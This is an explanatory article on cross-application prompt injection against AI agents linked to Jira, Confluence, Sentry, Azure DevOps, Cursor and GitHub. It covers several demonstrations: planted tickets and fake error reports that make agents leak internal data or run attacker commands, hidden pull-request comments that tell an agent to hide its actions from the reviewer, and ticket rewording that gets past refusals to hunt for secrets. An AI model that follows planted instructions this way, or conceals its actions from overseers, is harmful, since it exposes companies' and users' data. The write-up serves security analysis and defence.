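# Cross-application attacks on AI agents connected to Jira, Confluence and other work tools

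## How AI agents are connected to Jira, Confluence and other work tools

In a cross-application attack on an AI agent, someone places text in one workplace application that makes the agent do something harmful in another. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It sends a request to outside software, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next request. Companies now connect agents to the software their staff use to plan, document and discuss work. Jira and Confluence, both made by the Australian company Atlassian, are a good example because customers' messages arrive in the Jira family of products, staff keep internal knowledge in Confluence, and one agent can often reach both.

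### What the tools hold and who writes in them

Jira is an issue tracker. Each work item, which most people call an issue or a ticket, has a title, a description, a status and an assignee, and accumulates comments, attachments and a log of changes. Developers, testers and managers write most of this, and anyone with access to the project can read it. Some organisations, including open-source projects, also let the public file issues.

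A service desk is an issue tracker that takes requests from the public. In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk, a customer fills in a form or sends an email, and the request appears to support staff as a ticket. Staff can add an internal note or send a reply that the customer sees. A stranger can therefore add text to the company's system and read some of what staff write there.

Confluence is a wiki where employees keep pages, blog posts, whiteboards and databases, grouped into spaces. It typically holds support procedures, product plans and notes on past incidents. Most readers are colleagues, but an author can restrict a page to named people or open it to anyone with a public link.

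### One harmless run

Suppose a customer reports through the service desk that data exports have failed since Monday. A support engineer asks an assistant to triage the ticket, which means working out whether the problem is already known and leaving a comment with the next step.

The assistant reaches Jira and Confluence through a connector, software that lets an agent read from or act in another application. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and tools. The program containing the assistant is the MCP client, and the connector is an MCP server, which offers the client tools and a description of each. The tool names in the table below come from Atlassian's *Supported tools*, which lists the tools on the company's own MCP server.

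| Step | Tool call | What enters the model's context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | General instructions, tool descriptions, the request to triage | Assistant's maker, Atlassian, the engineer |
| 2 | getJiraIssue | The ticket's title, description and fields | Mostly the customer |
| 3 | searchConfluence | A list of pages that match the query | The engineer's colleagues |
| 4 | getConfluenceContent | The text of a page on failed exports | The engineer's colleagues |
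| 5 | addOrEditJiraIssueComment | The comment, then confirmation that Jira saved it | The model |

The context is the whole text that the model has before it when it produces its next words. A tool call is itself a piece of that text: the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, the client recognises the format and sends the request, and the client then adds the result to the context. The model runs again over everything gathered so far. By step 5 a stranger's complaint, an internal procedure and the engineer's request all sit in one sequence. (The real run has a preliminary call as well, since every request to Atlassian's server needs the identifier of the customer's site.)

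Clients mark where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than the contents of a document. But the markers are in the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as the text they separate, and the difference in authority is a learned tendency. Models have no separate channel for instructions, whereas a programmer can pass a customer's name to a database separately from the command, as a value that the database will never execute.

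The agent also could not do its job if it ignored what the ticket asks for. The customer's words determine the search in step 3, and a ticket normally asks someone to restart something, check something or send a log. Even in the harmless run, then, the agent takes some direction from an outsider. It has to judge which parts of that direction serve the engineer's purpose, using the same model that reads the text.

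### Rovo and the permissions of its user

Companies commonly give an agent this kind of access in one of three ways. The first is Rovo, Atlassian's own AI assistant, launched in 2024. It offers search, a chat window and agents that employees can configure for particular jobs. According to Atlassian's *Meet Rovo*, the company automatically activates AI, including Rovo, on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, Cross, Atlassian's chief information security officer, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as providers of Rovo's language models, with models that Atlassian hosts itself as an option.

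When the engineer triages the ticket in Rovo's chat window, the engineer's permissions apply. Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* describes the agent as acting on behalf of the person who uses it. The agent cannot answer from pages that person cannot view, or comment if that person cannot. This is delegated permission, which Cross describes as the user's permissions, "never the agent creator's".

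Permissions work differently in automations, which are rules that run when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a new ticket, and can start a Rovo agent. A Jira customer reported that an agent started this way had posted a comment linking to a Confluence page that the person who triggered the rule had no right to view. The link led to an error message, so the comment revealed that the page existed but not what it contained. Rovo's chat window had correctly omitted the page. Atlassian replied in *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* that this was intended, and that agents in automations always use the permissions of the "connection user" because there may be nobody present when the rule runs. As Zimmerman (2026) understands it in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, that user is whoever created or edited the rule and connected Rovo to it, and the rule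 can then put the agent's answer into comments, fields or emails. If an administrator built the triage rule, a customer's new ticket could start an agent with the administrator's permissions.

Atlassian is also moving towards agents that have their own access. Administrators can already set the apps and groups that every future agent will receive by default, as Atlassian's *Manage default access for future agents* explains. In October 2026 the company announced its Agentic Multiplayer Protocol. Under the protocol, administrators assign each agent an identity, authority and scope, Dotson (2026) reported in *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work side by side*. The protocol is partly meant to provide a usable record of what agents do. A customer had complained, in Atlassian's *Rovo needs a dedicated system identity so audit logs reflect agent-initiated changes*, that Jira's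 history showed an agent's edit as though the user had made it by hand. Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wants agents' edits to be visible but does not want responsibility to pass to the software. He told Ang (2026), in *‘The accountability is with Mike’*, that an imagined employee who uses ChatGPT remains accountable.

### What Rovo can reach by default

Rovo connects to many products besides Atlassian's own. Cross counts more than 50 connectors to the Teamwork Graph, Atlassian's map of a company's documents, tasks and people and how they are linked. Atlassian's *Teamwork Graph connector types* sorts the connectors by how they obtain content, which determines how much of another application an agent can search.

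| Connector type | What Rovo can draw on | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Synced, organisation level | An index of all the content in the connected workspace | An administrator adds it |
| Synced, user level | An index of what one person can open; on by default for Google Drive | The person connects an account |
| Direct | Live results from the other application, with no stored copy; for example Gmail, Outlook Mail and Slack | An administrator adds it |
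| Smart Link | Only linked items that the person has already seen in Atlassian's products | The person connects an account |

Smart Link connectors are the default type, and Atlassian's *Manage connector details* lists 32 applications they cover, with content ranging from Figma designs to Salesforce accounts and Stripe invoices. Administrators can add fuller connectors for many other applications, including GitHub, SharePoint, ServiceNow, Zendesk and the personnel system Workday. Even when Rovo has indexed a whole workspace, it is supposed to show each person only what that person may see in the original application. This protection depends on the settings in the original application, so a file that nobody has restricted may appear in anyone's search or in any agent's work.

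Rovo and its agents can use the tools in a separate set of "included" connectors without any setup by an administrator, once the employee has signed in to the outside service. These tools include read-only MCP integrations with services such as GitHub, Notion and the error-tracking service Sentry. Some administrators were alarmed to find these integrations listed on their sites as "Installed by system". Atlassian's *Understand read-only MCP integrations* says that the entries are placeholders, that no data flows until a user signs in, and that an administrator must explicitly grant write access.

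Other defaults are more open. Everyone in the organisation can create agents, and everyone can use a new agent unless its owner restricts it. Rovo can also search the web and open public web pages. An administrator can turn both off, but Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* warns that a connected tool may still work afterwards, because connected applications have separate settings.

### Outside assistants and coding tools

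In the second arrangement, the assistant runs outside Atlassian. The engineer might work in Claude Desktop, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI's Codex, all of which Atlassian supports as clients of its MCP server. The engineer signs in to Atlassian once through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person authorise a program without giving it their password. If an administrator allows it, a program can instead use an API token, a long secret string that replaces the sign-in. With either method, the server allows only what the authenticated user may already do, according to Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization*.

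Atlassian's *Govern external AI access with the Rovo MCP server* describes how a request is handled. The assistant sends the request to the MCP server, which checks that the company allows this assistant and that the user has the necessary permission. The server then fetches the data and returns it to the assistant. Atlassian no longer controls that copy of the data. The Confluence page on failed exports is now in the context of another company's product, alongside data from the engineer's other connectors, and the assistant can pass any of this data to any of those connectors.

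Atlassian's server can do much more than the triage run needs. It can create pages, change who may view them, open a page to the public by link, merge code in Atlassian's code host Bitbucket, and search a company's recorded meetings. The tools for permanently deleting Jira items and for managing Jira projects are off until an administrator enables them. Nearly a third of the operations that customers' agents perform over MCP create or update something, according to Atlassian figures reported by TechInformed.

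Through the Teamwork Graph, the server can return data from development services linked to Jira, such as proposed code changes and software build records. For Azure DevOps, GitLab, Jenkins and Spinnaker, the "existing permissions" that Atlassian applies are the user's permissions in Jira, not those in the service itself. An employee without access in GitLab may therefore still be able to use an agent to get the GitLab details attached to a Jira ticket.

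Programmers often use a third arrangement, a community MCP server that they run themselves. A popular choice is *MCP Atlassian*, a free package whose PyPI listing describes it as "Not an official Atlassian product". The programmer creates an API token and pastes it into the settings of a coding tool such as Cursor, which then starts the server on the programmer's machine. The package provides 93 tools and also works with versions of Jira and Confluence that companies run on their own hardware. The server has the same permissions as the token's owner. Its requests go directly to the company's Jira and Confluence rather than through Atlassian's MCP server, so administrators can't block them by turning off groups of tools in Atlassian's server. A coding tool can usually also edit source files and run commands, so one agent can reach the company's tickets, its wiki and the programmer's own computer.

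### The same run with a hostile ticket

Suppose the customer is an attacker. The ticket still complains about exports, but it also contains a passage telling the agent to look up an unrelated internal page and include the contents in its reply. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. "Planted text" refers to the passage, or to the ticket or page that carries it. The method is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't type the request into the assistant. The attacker needs no account with access to Confluence, because the agent reads the planted text when the engineer asks for help with the ticket. Atlassian warns customers that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and can mistake a command in a document for one from the user.

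If the agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Confluence receives a request under the engineer's name and correctly grants it, since the engineer is allowed to read the page. The permission check establishes whose access the agent is using but not whose instructions it is following, so delegated permissions alone cannot stop the attack.

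The programmer and writer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together make data theft possible: the agent can read private data, it also reads untrusted content, which an attacker could have written, and it has some means of passing information to outsiders. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, applied the term to a case almost identical to the triage run, after the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through a support ticket. Atlassian's MCP server could read private data, take in text from public issues, and send data out by posting replies to those issues. Willison concluded that any MCP server combining the three is "insecure by design". In the triage run, the Confluence page is the private data, the ticket is the untrusted content, and the comment is the way to send data out. The agent needs all three to do its job. The trifecta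 is a test only for exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who is not allowed to have it. An agent that cannot send anything out can still overwrite a page or close a ticket on an attacker's behalf.

The potential harm depends on the blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or send once the agent has been steered. The same ticket has very different blast radii in different settings. For an engineer using Rovo's chat window, the blast radius covers the Jira projects and Confluence spaces the engineer can access, and the outside services they have signed in to. An outside assistant adds every other connector in that assistant, and a coding tool adds the files and commands on the machine. In an automation, the blast radius depends on the connection user's access, regardless of who opened the ticket.

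An attack is cross-application when text planted in one application leads the agent to read or act in another. The hostile ticket counts because the agent takes the data from Confluence, even though the stolen text ends up back in Jira. With more connectors, an attack could also run from a ticket to a code repository, or from a shared file to a mailbox. Jira's access rules cover who may read and comment on the ticket, and Confluence's cover who may open the page, but neither set covers the agent copying text from the page into the comment.

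## How outsiders get text into what the agent reads

The hostile ticket in the triage example came through a service desk, which is meant to accept text from outsiders. Other routes are less obvious, because a page or comment that requires a company login to view can still contain text an outsider wrote.

| Route | Who can write | Login needed | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service desk portal | Customers, or anyone if the company leaves the portal open | None or a customer account, depending on settings | Title, description, form fields, later replies |
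| Support email | Anyone who knows the address | None, unless the desk accepts only known senders | Subject and body as a ticket, replies as comments |
| Partner account | Contractors, suppliers and other invited outsiders | An account that the company grants | Comments, pages and messages, in the same form as a colleague's |
| Uploaded file | Anyone who can file a ticket or share a document | Whatever the ticket or file store requires | The file's text, if the connector extracts it |
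| Page from a connected service | Anyone who can edit or share it; for the web, anyone | None for a web page, otherwise an account with that service | A search excerpt or the full text |
| Pull request | Any user of the code host if the project is public, otherwise its members | An account on the code host | Title, description and comments, including text that a browser hides |
| Automated error report | Anyone who copies a key from a website | None beyond the key | The error message and the details attached to it |

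Nearly every portal form has a free-text box for describing the problem, and an outsider can write instructions to the agent there, which a drop-down menu wouldn't allow. Like Cato Networks, the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack that starts with a support ticket.

Some companies copy tickets created from email into other systems. Support staff may work in Zendesk, for example, while a synchronisation rule creates a matching issue in the developers' Jira project. The sender cannot open that project, but a coding agent that reads only that project can still read customers' email. The copied issue may also show the name of the integration's account instead of the sender's. Accepting email only from known customers limits who can use this route, but an attacker can become a customer or break into a customer's mailbox.

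A company can invite a partner, such as a supplier, to write in a Jira project, a Confluence space or a shared Slack channel, and anyone who steals the partner's password can write there too. Whether an agent gets the text inside an uploaded file depends largely on the connector. Some connectors return only the file's name, while others extract the text of a PDF or spreadsheet. Extraction generally ignores colour and size, so it includes white text on a white page.

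Rovo's connections to outside services add to what strangers can supply. A stranger can often share a Google Drive document with an employee whose address they know, unless the company blocks outside sharing, and Rovo may then index it. Anyone can send mail to an inbox that Rovo searches. (A link that fills in a Rovo prompt also delivers an outsider's words, but as the user's own message.)

### False error reports in Sentry

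Sentry collects reports of software errors. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a description of the failure for developers to review later. Visitors have no Sentry password, so the code uses the project's public key, called a DSN, which anyone can find in the website's code. Anyone with the key can file a report but cannot read other people's reports. As long as only people read the reports, a false one mostly wastes a developer's time.

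In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security firm, showed that a false report could do much more once a coding agent read it. The firm calls the attack "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website and sends Sentry an invented error. The error contains advice on how to resolve it, including a command. According to Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026), the attacker adds formatting to the error message and the names of its context fields so that the result looks identical to Sentry's own template.

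The attack continues only when a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, finds the supposed advice and runs the command. This installs and runs a software package that the attacker controls, on the developer's machine and with the developer's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen password. The package can then find cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories, and send them to the attacker.

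Tenet reported several numbers, which measure different things:

- **2,388 organisations** had a valid key that an outsider could use. Since Sentry's design puts the key in public view, this is a count of places where an attacker could file a false report. It does not show how many of the organisations have agents that read the reports.
- **More than 100 organisations** had agents that acted on an injected error. TechSpective (2026) reported that one belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion.
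- **85%** was the success rate in controlled tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives this figure for an attack that hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It is safer to read it as a result for particular agents and wording than as the chance that an attack on a typical company succeeds.

The tests involved more than 100 organisations and used agents belonging to real companies. According to CPO Magazine, the attack succeeded at Fortune 500 companies. But researchers sent the reports, and Tenet Security describes the work as "controlled testing".

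Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop them from running the code. Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web reported that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one particular string. Sentry has a point about the difficulty of screening incoming reports, because genuine ones also come from strangers' browsers and it has no reliable way to tell an invented crash from a real one. But its MCP server could, for instance, keep the reporter's text visibly separate from Sentry's own, although a model might still follow instructions in the reporter's text.

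TechSpective reports that other monitoring services, Cloudflare and Datadog, also use public keys for writing data. The Next Web gives the same warning about support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation.

In August, Tenet described another attack through Sentry, this time involving two agents. SecurityWeek reported that Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a false report and recommended the fake fix in it. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. By then, the fix looked like Seer's advice rather than text from a stranger. The same thing could happen in Jira if a triage agent summarised a hostile ticket in an internal comment and a coding agent later read the comment.

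### Hidden text in Azure DevOps pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that a colleague reviews before accepting. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's suite for managing software projects, a pull request's description can include HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that a browser does not display. Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps gets the description from the programming interface, which returns the comments word for word. An agent can therefore read text in a pull request that a human reviewer does not see.

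Francisco Rosales, a researcher at Manifold Security, published an attack using this difference on 21 July 2026. Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026), a blog post from another security vendor, describes the test. Rosales placed hidden instructions in a pull request, and a reviewer asked an agent to review it. The agent started a software release process in a different project, read a confidential wiki page and pasted its contents into a comment on the pull request. The instructions also told it to leave all this out of its summary to the reviewer. Manifold got the same result with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

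This attacker needs more access than the one in Tenet's case. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that access to one project is enough, but a private project requires an account. A contractor or someone who had taken over an employee's login could have one. The account did not need access to the release process or the wiki, because the agent used the reviewer's access.

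Manifold's proof of concept shows that the path exists with two current agents, but it does not measure how often they would follow it.

Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting into this server. It wraps outside text in markers to help the model distinguish that text from instructions. Microsoft had applied it to the tools that return wiki pages and the output of build and release processes, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. Microsoft's security team acknowledged the report and began assessing it, but by 22 July the company had not shipped a fix or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw.

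Applying spotlighting to descriptions would close an obvious gap, but it would still depend on the model following the markers. Removing hidden comments before the agent reads the description would be more reliable and would probably lose little useful information, since they often contain only notes for people filling in a template. Removing them would not have stopped Tenet's false error reports, where the planted text was visible.

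### How much outside text MCP servers pass on

Both cases concern a single server. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Notion and Slack, and the community Atlassian server, which had 73 tools at the time. The Arizona State University team drew at most ten tools from each server, 177 in all, and gives no separate result for Atlassian.

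They began with a program called MCPSec, which uses a language model to look for weaknesses without running a tool or reading its code. From the tool's name, description and list of inputs, it infers where the data probably comes from and traces a possible path to the agent's context. It then rates the path on four properties:

- how faithfully the tool preserves outside text;
- whether an attacker can write that text with no login, with an account on the platform, or only with access to the victim's machine;
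- whether the output has room for instructions, as a comment does and a yes-or-no value does not;
- whether anything filters the text on the way.

MCPSec flagged 143 of the 177 tools. The researchers then ran those tools with harmless inputs and recorded what each tool received from the outside service and what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Tools | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text word for word | 16 | 11.2% |
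| Outside text after reformatting or selection of fields | 88 | 61.5% |
| Only metadata | 20 | 14.0% |
| No outside data | 19 | 13.3% |

The first two rows add up to 104 tools, or 72.7%, that could carry outside text to the model. Reformatting offers little protection, because moving a ticket's description into a labelled field leaves its sentences intact. The percentage covers only tools that MCPSec had already flagged, so it overstates the rate among tools in general. The 104 tools make up about 59% of the whole sample, but the team did not run this test on the 34 tools that MCPSec had not flagged.

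The researchers also tested whether an instruction could reach the agent through these tools. They put a meaningless marker in places they controlled, such as an issue's body, a message and a page property, then called the tool and looked for the marker in its output. If it appeared, they replaced it with attack text inside their own running copy of the server, so no attack text was ever on a live service where someone else's agent might find it. The test confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable. It did not show that the other 82 were safe, because some required a paid plan and testing others would have meant deleting or publishing something.

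Zhang and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's instructions can reach the model intact, whether or not any model follows them. They chose this definition because compliance varies with the model and the wording. For an attack to succeed, someone must also give the agent a task that leads it to the planted text, and the model must follow the instructions. The agent then needs a tool that can do what the attacker wants, and the action must get past any request for human approval. The team completed an attack in one case, in which an agent with a browser tool was asked to summarise a web page and sent stored login data to a remote server. The data was fake and the agent ran locally.

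Of the 143 tools the study flagged, 132 did not filter outside text at all, five filtered it partially, and six filtered it effectively. When the team read the code and found that a predicted attack would fail, the usual reason was that the tool happened to reduce the text to an identifier, a count or a status code, which was all its job required.

Some tools return text written by outsiders in ways that are easy to overlook. A simpler AI reviewer that the team used for comparison classified merging a pull request and looking up a user's profile as safe operations on a trusted platform. It did not account for the pull request title and user biography in the results, which other people write. A tool that renames a Slack user group may also return the group's existing description, though the team found this path in the code and could not test it without a paid workspace. To find out what text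 outsiders can get to an agent, administrators therefore need to check the fields in every tool's response, including tools that appear only to write.

### Why a filter at the entrance catches so little

Planted text is hard to filter out because ordinary bug reports contain the same kinds of material. A good bug report gives the command that triggers the fault, the resulting log, and a link to a file or an earlier discussion. The reporter often also asks developers to run the command with the new version, compare the output, or restart the service. Blocking commands and links would remove many of the reports developers most want to receive.

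The wording of a ticket alone often doesn't show whether it is an attack. A request to install and run a package may be an honest way to reproduce a fault or the start of an attack, depending on what the package does and where the reader runs it. Zhang and colleagues note that planted text often consists of harmless-looking sentences that become malicious only in the context of the agent's task. A filter at the service desk has no information about which agent will read the ticket or which tools that agent will have.

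Filters for known phrases are also easy to get around. Sentry's filter blocks one string, so an attacker can use a different one. In Tenet's August work, one AI agent developed the attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept, until the target ran the attack. This was a laboratory test with two separate sessions, but it suggests that rewording an attack takes little effort. A second language model can judge meaning better than a list of phrases can, but it has to read the same hostile text and can be fooled by it.

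Filters also cause problems when they stop honest tickets. Suppose a service desk receives 10,000 tickets a month, one of them hostile, and its filter wrongly stops 1% of the honest ones. Staff would have to release about 100 honest tickets for every attack, and would soon be approving them without much thought.

It is still worth limiting the text an agent reads. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a tool return only what the task needs, so an agent checking whether a ticket is open would receive its status but not its text. The triage agent from the earlier example can't avoid the text, because it has to read the customer's description to find out what went wrong.

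## How planted text uses the access of the person the agent works for

Once a hostile ticket is in the agent's context, the possible damage depends on what the engineer may do, because each application checks the engineer's permissions and not the attacker's. In the hostile version of the triage run, the checks turn out like this:

| The agent's request | Does the attacker have access? | Does the engineer? | Result |
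|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Yes, as the customer who filed it | Yes | Allowed |
| Search Confluence | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Read an unrelated internal page | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Reply on the ticket | Yes, as the customer | Yes | Allowed, and the attacker can read the reply |

Every permission check works correctly, so the activity looks normal afterwards. Underhill notes that each step in the Azure DevOps attack looked authorised because the agent used the reviewer's permissions.

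An agent that can see and change only what its user can may still have far more access than its task needs. Triage needs one ticket and a few pages, while the engineer may be able to open thousands. Organisations often present this arrangement as a safeguard. Defra's *Atlassian Rovo (Remote) MCP Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, describes it as an example of least privilege, although least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Users also approve scopes during setup, such as permission to read Jira issues, but a scope like that limits what kind of action the agent can take, not which issues it reads.

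To stop the attack, a permission check would also need to consider the content that led to the request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate the flow of authority from the flow of content. In the triage run, authority passes from the engineer to the assistant and then to Atlassian's server. Content passes from the attacker to the ticket, into the model's context, and on into the request for the Confluence page. Jira and Confluence check only the authority. Surapani and colleagues propose that every tool call depend on both whether the user has delegated the action and whether the content behind it should be allowed to cause it. The paper bases this proposal on a review of 89 sources and reports no experiment testing how well it works.

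Some researchers define "confused deputy" in a way that leaves this attack out. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term for an agent that has more access than its user. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, the condition is:

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

An agent with administrative access to a personnel database might give an employee everyone's salaries, even though the employee cannot open the database. Delegated permissions prevent this by limiting the agent to what its user can access. They don't prevent the attack through a ticket, because the user is an engineer who is allowed to open the page. The attacker is not allowed to open it, but no application checks the attacker's access. An automation that runs with an administrator's access can have both problems, because the customer whose ticket starts it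 lacks the access that the agent has.

### Cato Networks' support ticket

Cato Networks demonstrated the attack on Atlassian's products in June 2025, a month after Atlassian launched its MCP server. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe what happened:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket containing planted text through Jira Service Management.
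2. A support engineer handled the ticket with Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which reached Jira through Atlassian's MCP server.
3. The agent followed the planted text and retrieved internal data that the engineer could see and the customer could not.
4. The agent wrote the data into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The attacker never connected to the MCP server. Cato calls the method "Living Off AI", after "living off the land", the security term for attacks that use software already on the victim's system.

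An ordinary request, such as asking for a summary, is enough to trigger the attack. Waizel and colleagues add that a bot or automated integration can take the engineer's place, so no employee has to open the ticket.

In this test, the stolen data moved from the internal side of Jira Service Management to the customer's side without leaving the product. The same server can reach Confluence, and the method does not depend on where the data is, but Cato mentions only service desk data. Cato also does not say how many attempts it made or whether the engineer had to approve the tool calls. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack worked with the software of June 2025, but not how reliably.

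Cato also found many companies' service portals with a web search and described them as potential targets. Like Tenet's count of Sentry keys, the search shows where an attacker could submit text, but not which companies have agents that would read it. Cato's conclusion describes attackers gaining access "without ever authenticating", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* also describes an anonymous outsider. Both descriptions apply to portals that are open to anyone. If a company requires customer accounts, the attacker needs one, and the company can at least see which account sent the ticket.

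Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything in response, and found it hard to see what the company could fix. Cato recommended its own product, which can block or flag tool calls that create, add or edit something. Blocking those calls would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, but it would also stop a triage agent from leaving its comment.

### A partner's request that reaches every open issue

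Waizel and colleagues describe another attack, which they did not demonstrate. A company lets a partner submit enhancement requests through Jira Service Management, and an attacker takes over the partner's email account. The attacker submits a request with planted text that instructs the agent to add a comment to every open Jira issue. The comment announces an update to a Confluence page and links to a fake page that the attacker controls.

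The planted text takes effect only when a product manager answers the request with an automatic response template that uses MCP. The agent then adds the comments with the product manager's permissions. The next day a tester sees the comment on an issue, follows the link, finds nothing useful and closes the page. In Cato's account, the page has by then installed malware on the tester's machine, which the attacker uses to collect passwords and move further into the company.

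The first half of this is plausible. The partner can only file requests, while the product manager can comment throughout Jira, and Cato had already shown an agent writing to Jira on an outsider's behalf. The comments would probably carry the product manager's name, so colleagues would have more reason to trust the link than one emailed by a stranger.

The second half of the scenario is weaker. Opening a web page does not normally install malware, so the attacker would also need a browser flaw or a way to persuade the tester to run a file, and Cato does not explain this step. Commenting on every open issue could also take hundreds of tool calls and notify many of the people following those issues, so a careful attacker would choose only a few. Even so, the scenario shows how an agent can cause harm without sending any data out, simply by writing something that employees will believe.

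### Zenity's experiment with Cursor

*AgentFlayer*, published by Zenity Labs in August 2025, describes an experiment involving data outside Jira. Zenity connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to Jira through an MCP server. A programmer can ask Cursor to fix the fault described in an assigned ticket, which gives the agent a reason to read both the ticket and the code. In the experiment, an outsider gets text into Jira by emailing a support address whose messages sync from Zendesk to Jira.

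The first test targeted secrets stored in the code repository. Zenity switched on auto-run, a setting that let Cursor make tool calls without asking for approval. The first ticket asked openly for API keys, and Cursor refused on the grounds that searching for and exposing them would be bad security practice. Zenity then rewrote the ticket, giving the secret an innocent name and describing what it looked like. Cursor searched the repository and found a JSON Web Token, a string that a program can present as proof that someone has signed in. According to Zenity, the token could then reach the attacker through a comment on the Jira ticket, which may sync back to the sender through Zendesk, or through a web request to the attacker's server.

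The second test targeted files elsewhere on the programmer's computer. Zenity put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the folder where programmers normally keep real ones. Cursor's External-File Protection was on, but it did not stop the agent from reading files outside the project. Cursor refused several requests for the credentials but complied when Zenity encoded the instructions, presented them as part of a troubleshooting request and again avoided naming what it wanted. The agent searched the local folders, found the credentials and prepared to send them out.

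Zenity is inconsistent about whether auto-run was on in the second test. It says auto-run was on when describing the setup, but when reporting the result it says auto-run was off "out of caution" and that Cursor would otherwise have sent the credentials automatically. The test therefore shows an agent finding the credentials and preparing the request to send them, but it does not clearly show the data leaving without a person's approval.

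When Cursor refused, it said this was because the ticket asked for sensitive data, not because the request came from a ticket. Once the wording hid what the data was, the agent treated the instructions as part of the fault it had to investigate. A model that is more suspicious of requests for secrets would be harder to attack, but it still would not be checking who made the request.

Zenity labels the attack "0click". The victim does not have to click on anything the attacker sent, but a programmer must still ask Cursor to handle the ticket. Willison (2025) wrote that Cursor would then act on the instructions "at least some of the time". The experiment does not support a much stronger claim, because Zenity does not count its failed attempts.

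Zenity told Cursor about the attack on 27 June 2025. Three days later Cursor replied that this was "a known issue" and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data put users at serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a `.cursorignore` file so that the agent would not open them. The advice about trusted content is hard to follow with Jira, because a company can trust Atlassian's server and still receive tickets through it from strangers.

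### What Cursor has changed since

Cursor has since added controls on what its agent can run and read. Version 2.0 introduced a sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's commands. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands could not reach the network or write outside the project and a temporary folder, but they could still read the rest of the file system.

On 29 May 2026 Cursor made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default. A small language model, the classifier, reviews tool calls that are neither on the user's list of approved calls nor able to run in the sandbox. On 1 October Cursor added an optional Workspace mode, in which the agent must ask before reading files outside the project. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes these settings, and applying them to Zenity's tests gives the following:

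| Step in Zenity's tests | What happens under the current defaults |
|---|---|
| Fetch the ticket through the Jira connector | Runs at once if the user has approved that call in advance; otherwise the classifier reviews it |
| Search the project for a token | Runs without approval |
| Read credentials elsewhere on the computer | Runs without approval unless the user or an administrator has chosen Workspace mode |
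| Post a Jira comment or fetch a web address | Runs at once if the user has approved that call in advance; otherwise the classifier reviews it |

The main improvement, shown in the last row, is that the classifier now checks the agent's tool calls before they run, although Cursor warns that it makes mistakes. In Zenity's first test, there was no such check. A programmer who has approved Jira comments in advance, perhaps because the agent writes them every day, loses that protection for the comments, which are the route back to the attacker. The outside credentials are as readable by default as they were in 2025. External-File Protection still covers only creating, changing and deleting files. Users can also choose Run Everything, which runs every tool call automatically with no classifier and no sandbox.

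### A public issue and private repositories on GitHub

About three weeks before Cato published its demonstration, the Swiss security firm Invariant Labs showed the same kind of attack on GitHub. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a programmer with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue in the public repository. The programmer uses Claude Desktop with GitHub's official MCP server, which can access all the repositories.

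The attacker filed an issue asking for more information about the project's author. The programmer then asked Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the programmer's salary and the programmer's plans to move to South America. Invariant had set up the account and repositories for the test.

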